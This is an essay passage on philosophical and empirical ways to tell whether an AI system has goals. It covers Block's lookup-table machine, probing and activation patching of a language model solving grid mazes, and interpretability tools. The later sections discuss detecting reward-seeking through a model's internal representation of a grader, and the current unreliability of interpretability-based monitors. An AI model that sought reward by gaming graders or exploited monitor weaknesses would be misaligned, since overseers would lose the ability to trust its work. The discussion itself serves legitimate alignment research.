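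One commenter compared goals to anger, an internal state that helps us predict who will throw a punch. Two equally angry people may act differently if one is tired and goes to bed, and a calm person can pretend to be angry. Shimi replied that if someone would act the same in every possible situation whether they were angry or pretending, the difference wouldn't matter to anyone worried about being punched.

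Another commenter objected that if a property predicts behaviour because it causes that behaviour, we have no reason to define it by the behaviour. For example, we can predict that someone with flu will cough, but flu is an infection, and smoke might make another person cough in exactly the same way. The commenter thought goals were also causes, so that an agent walks to the coin because it wants the coin.

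Shimi agreed that the argument failed but kept the conclusion, admitting that he had no conclusive argument for it. In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi denies being a behaviourist and accepts that examining a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. The remaining disagreement is about whether facts about a system's internals are only evidence of its goal or also partly constitute it.

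### A machine with every answer stored

To settle that, it would help to compare two systems that behave alike but work differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. People could type only a finite, though vast, number of different conversations in an hour. A team of programmers stores every one in which the second speaker replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

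Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He claims only that this way of producing answers isn't intelligent, and he would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us.

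*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version of the thought experiment in which a computer replaces your brain. It looks up each pattern of signals from your senses in a huge set of spreadsheets, which list the signals to send to your muscles and the sheet to open next. Your body would behave just as before, and Pelczar defends a view on which this system would think as you do.

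Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha steers every conversation towards her nephew's wedding because she wants to hear about it, and the machine reproduces everything she would say. If the mapping identifies the goal, the machine wants to hear about the wedding too. A causal-role functionalist would probably disagree. Bertha's desire combines with beliefs, such as that her nephew is shy, to produce a tactful question, whereas the machine's only internal state is its place in a list. If purpose identifies the goal, the answer depends on where purposes come from. The programmers chose each line to imitate Bertha, so the machine's purpose might be imitation, but it has no purpose on accounts that require learning.

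In the corridor, one policy could compare its position with the coin's, while another looked up each situation in a table of only twenty lines. Both would always step towards the coin. It is less obvious here that the second policy has no goal, especially if it filled in the table by trial and error, as simple reinforcement learning programs do. On Butlin's account, that policy would have a goal, but an identical policy whose table a programmer had typed in would not. So perhaps Block's machine seems mindless more because other people did its thinking than because it uses a list. Block says that we need a "partly etiological" notion of intelligent behaviour, meaning one that depends partly on how the behaviour came about.

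We can also learn little from the machine about large trained networks. If the person had 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real network that can talk sensibly for an hour must work out its answers from more general patterns. One of Shimi's commenters pointed out that it is hard to see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike but did not think in much the same way.

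### Interpreting language models

Shimi's view is close to interpretationism, a family of theories that includes Dennett's intentional stance and the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* says that on an interpretationist view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025).

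*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes "language agents", programs that use a language model to control a character with a written memory. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then had a long series of conversations, and the party gradually took shape. Little besides the goal connects the conversations or explains the party.

*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers language models that invent a name for something new. If a model only passes on human writing, as a photocopier does, it is hard to explain how the name refers to anything, since no human has used it before. This would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions. Both arguments attribute mental states to a system because those states explain what it does.

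We could make excellent sense of what Block's machine says by supposing that it wanted to hear about the wedding, so an interpretationist must either accept that it did or add a condition about its internal workings. The party planner doesn't raise this problem, because its goal is a sentence in its description and its program considers its goals when it decides which new observations deserve attention. We could delete the sentence and see whether the party still took place. Ordinary networks don't store their goals in such a readable form, so researchers have to look for them in other ways.

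### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested the open language model GPT-OSS-20B in grids. The model chose one move at a time based on a text map that marked the goal square G. They instructed it to reach G in as few steps as possible. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with only 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids.

Besides rotating and reflecting grids, the researchers swapped the start and the goal, and again found no significant difference in 300 pairs of grids. A model that favoured one direction, like the always-right policy, would have done worse on some of these versions, so the result is reasonable evidence that the model was responding to the layout.

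The model's moves towards the useless key are harder to interpret. When a locked door made the key necessary, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. Without the door, about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those took it towards the key. This is limited evidence that the model was seeking the key, because it comes from few moves and two of the four directions on an open grid usually lead closer to any given square.

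Another set-up gives clearer evidence that keys attracted the model. Two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached G in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the instructions explained how keys open doors, so the model may have been preparing for a door that wasn't there. Its moves alone don't show whether it was pursuing keys or making a mistake about how to reach G.

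### Reading maps and plans

The researchers looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers what each square contained. They then combined the predictions into the map that the activations seemed to encode.

The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe identified only 39.1% on the same grids, so the information wasn't stored in a simple form. The better probe found the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on the grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess was less than two squares from the goal on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

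The researchers used a second decoder to try to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The model wrote out some reasoning before each answer, which changed what the researchers could recover.

| Information recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and the first five moves all right about 0.1% of the time. From the activations before reasoning, the decoder got all five right in 7.3% of cases. But a decoder could beat chance by repeating one move, because paths often continue in a straight line. A larger decoder did not consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the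 choice of the next move.

They also used the decoded maps to study the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, looking inside a model can help show whether an agent has made a mistake or has a different goal, which behaviour alone leaves open.

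However, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one at every grid size. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded one. Moves that weren't optimal on the decoded grid were usually optimal on the real one. The model evidently had information that the probe missed, so some of its apparent false beliefs may have been the probe's errors. The moves fitted the decoded grid better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

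It is also hard to say when an internal state is mistaken. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a written conversation, describes a pattern of activations that occurs when a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow at night. The network may be mistaking the cow for a horse, or the pattern may represent "horse or cow at night", in which case the network has made no mistake. The correlations fit both readings equally well. One solution, which resembles the historical theories about the frog, is to appeal to the pattern's purpose by asking what training optimised it to detect. A commenter prefers to appeal to its causal role by asking what the network goes on to predict. If the network confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, it has made a mistake, whatever its history.

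### Knowing where the goal is

Even a perfect probe for the goal square would show only that the model had information about the square's location. The map marks G, so any system that reads the map properly is likely to have that information. The probe can also find some of the walls, but nobody thinks the model's goal is to reach them. A model whose goal was to avoid G would also need information about its location. In the corridor, the network that always steps right receives the coin's position as part of its input, so a probe might well find that position in the network even though the agent never uses it.

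To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change that information and see what the model does. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in where the agent or goal was and called for different moves. They then replaced some of the activations from one run with those from the other, a technique called activation patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but only where the model read the grid or just before it answered. In a control test where both grids called for the same move, patching never changed the move.

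The model clearly needed the goal's position to solve the mazes, despite the single-layer result. The information was probably spread across layers. But patching every layer where the model reads the grid is almost like giving it a different grid, so we learn little about which internal states determine the model's behavior.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. Suppose researchers found a small group of activations that encoded the goal square, and the model walked to a new square whenever they edited them. This would show that the activations guided its movements, but not whether the model was trying to reach that square for its own sake, follow its instructions or please a grader.

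### Training a detector for goals

Rajcic and Søgaard describe an earlier attempt, made in 2024 by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, to detect goal-directedness itself from activations. Xu and Rivera trained some models with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback. Sparse feedback might come only when an agent reaches the coin, while dense feedback might come at every step. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart and took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness. But the classifier's labels came from how the models were trained, so it could be very accurate and still detect only some other effect of that training.

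Rajcic and Søgaard make two more general objections. First, systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. One mouse's search for cheese might involve different internal states from another's, and even one mouse might have several ways of searching. Second, a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while aware only that it was looking for something yellow, and then nothing inside it would correspond exactly to cheese.

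Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used classifiers to try to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded. That seems too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, the difference must be somewhere in the weights, even if these classifiers couldn't find it. The experiment also tested weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations, and sorting data points is at best a very simple goal.

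The objection about different mechanisms is more persuasive. It casts doubt on whether one detector will work for all networks, though it doesn't rule out detecting a goal in a particular one. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention research on mice in which brain activity tracked how far an animal had got through a task. They infer that an animal may not need to represent its goal explicitly to reach it. If so, a probe for the goal could fail even in a mouse that reliably reaches it.

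### What interpretability can do now

Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, might eventually provide the missing evidence. But its researchers have become less confident that they can explain large models completely. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

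Lindsey argues that looking inside models is becoming more urgent, partly because their written reasoning may reveal less and less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text are proving workable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

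Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a related tool called the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It is more reliable than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. If such a tool found the concept of a grader while a model was writing code, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned one, that would be a useful clue that the model was seeking reward. But a model can represent a grader without seeking reward. Investigators would still have to change what the model believed about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or edit the model's activations, and see whether the code changed.

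For now, these tools can more easily show that a model was considering something on one occasion than that it pursues a goal across many contexts.

### Purposes or causal roles?

In principle, looking inside policies could distinguish ones with exactly the same mapping. The earlier agent always steps right because it wrongly assumes that the coin is there. Suppose its network contains a state that represents the coin's position, and another part that steps towards whatever position that state indicates. The state is stuck on "right", and if we edit it to say "left", the agent walks left. A second agent also always steps right, but its network contains neither part. Changing the coin's position or the starting position would not reveal the difference, because both agents step right in all twenty situations.

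Shimi could correctly answer that the difference doesn't matter for safety as long as nobody edits or retrains the agents. But developers often retrain their models, and the two agents might then learn quite different things. A defender of mappings could instead count our edits as extra inputs. But the agents have different internal states, so to compare them we have to match the states that play the same part in each, and we are then identifying goals by causal roles.

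We have to describe the roles fairly broadly to avoid the chauvinism about Martians that Block describes. "A state that represents where the coin is and guides the agent there" could fit many mechanisms. That description also includes where the agent is heading, so someone who identifies goals by purpose can readily accept it and say that the edit shows what the state is for.

The two views give different answers when a system is damaged, as with the thirsty animal with a brain injury. Suppose damage to the first agent disconnects the state from the part that controls movement, so that editing the state no longer has any effect. The state no longer plays its causal role, but its purpose may still be to guide the agent to the coin. Examining the damaged network won't settle whether it still has that purpose, because both sides can agree on exactly how the network works. Copies saved before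 the damage would show what the state used to do, but that is evidence of its current purpose only if purposes depend on history.
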